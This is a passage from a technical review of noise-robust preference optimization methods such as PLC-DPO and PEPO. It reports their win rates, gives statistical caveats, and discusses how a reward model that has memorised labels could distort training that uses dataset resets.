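With changed labels, the noise term did better alone than in the full method. But the standard error of each win rate is close to 1 point, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Changing a quarter of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by only 0.26 points, which suggests that the test is not sensitive enough to compare methods for handling noise.

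An online version is closer to the combined methods described earlier. In each of three rounds, it trained on newly labelled pairs and half of the stored ones. DPO-COV reached 7.87%, compared with 6.58% for online DPO, again a small difference.

### Letting the policy correct the labels

PLC-DPO goes further and can reverse a label. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with a running average. A high margin suggests that the label is right, a low margin suggests that it is flipped, and a margin near the average suggests that the answers are about equally good. The method uses this comparison to blend three losses, one that follows the label, one that reverses it and one that pulls the margin towards zero.

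PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and the next-best method won 55.5%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. Cho and colleagues also flipped some of the training labels for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the results with DPO trained on unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs |
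|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% |

PLC-DPO led at every level of label flipping, but the benchmark has only 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of more than 5 points. That probably explains why both methods seemed to do best with 20% of the labels flipped. PLC-DPO also did better on this benchmark than on two others. With the original labels, the same model won 66.9% here but only 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on Anthropic's dialogues.

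A policy that learns something false early on may reverse the labels that contradict it, and so reinforce its own mistake. Cho and colleagues tested this with 20% of labels flipped. Given one flipped and one unflipped pair, the method assigned the higher flip weight to the flipped pair about 73% of the time, which is much better than chance but leaves many errors.

The method also treats far more labels as suspect than it should. When 5% of labels were deliberately flipped, it gave 26.5% of its total weight to the possibility of a flip. Natural errors may account for some of this, but the running average also contributes. If the average margin is 2, a pair with a margin of 1 counts as evidence of a flip, even though its positive margin agrees with the label. Reversing such a pair keeps its margin from growing, so part of PLC-DPO's advantage may come from limiting overconfidence in correct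 labels. This would help explain why it also beat DPO on data without added noise.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. A chance pattern in one part is unlikely to recur in the others, but a bias that all the labellers share will. The guarantee against over-optimization covers only problems small enough to treat every answer separately. Splitting the data also leaves each policy with fewer pairs to learn from.

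### Resets and memorised scores

Dataset resets don't train the policy on the labels again, so the policy can't overfit to them directly, as it can with DPO. But the policy could still be affected by overfitting in the reward model. If the stored answers come from the pairs used to train the reward model, that model may have memorised which ones labellers chose. Its scores for these answers and close variants would then be less reliable than its scores for new text.

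The risk should depend on where the stored answer is cut. If the cut falls in the last tenth of a chosen answer, the completed text is nearly the same as the stored text, and the reward model may score it highly whatever the policy adds. An error that affects every continuation equally does little harm, because the value function learns to predict it and the advantages stay the same. The error matters when it raises the scores of some continuations more than others, for example by rewarding the policy for reproducing the stored ending. An earlier cut leaves more room for new text, so memorised scores should matter less.

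This concern is inferred from how reward models overfit, and DR-PO's experiments did not measure the effect. The main runs did not restart from preference pairs, and the transfer test on news articles did not examine the reward model's scores at the reset points. A reward model trained for a single pass may have memorised too little for the effect to matter.

A team could check for this overfitting directly by adapting Bai and colleagues' split-data test. It would fit a reward model to half of the pairs, then train one policy with resets to answers from that half and another with resets to answers from the other half. If the first policy earned higher scores from the reward model but human judges rated it no better, memorised scores would be the likely cause. The team could avoid the problem by resetting only to answers from pairs that were not used to fit the reward model.
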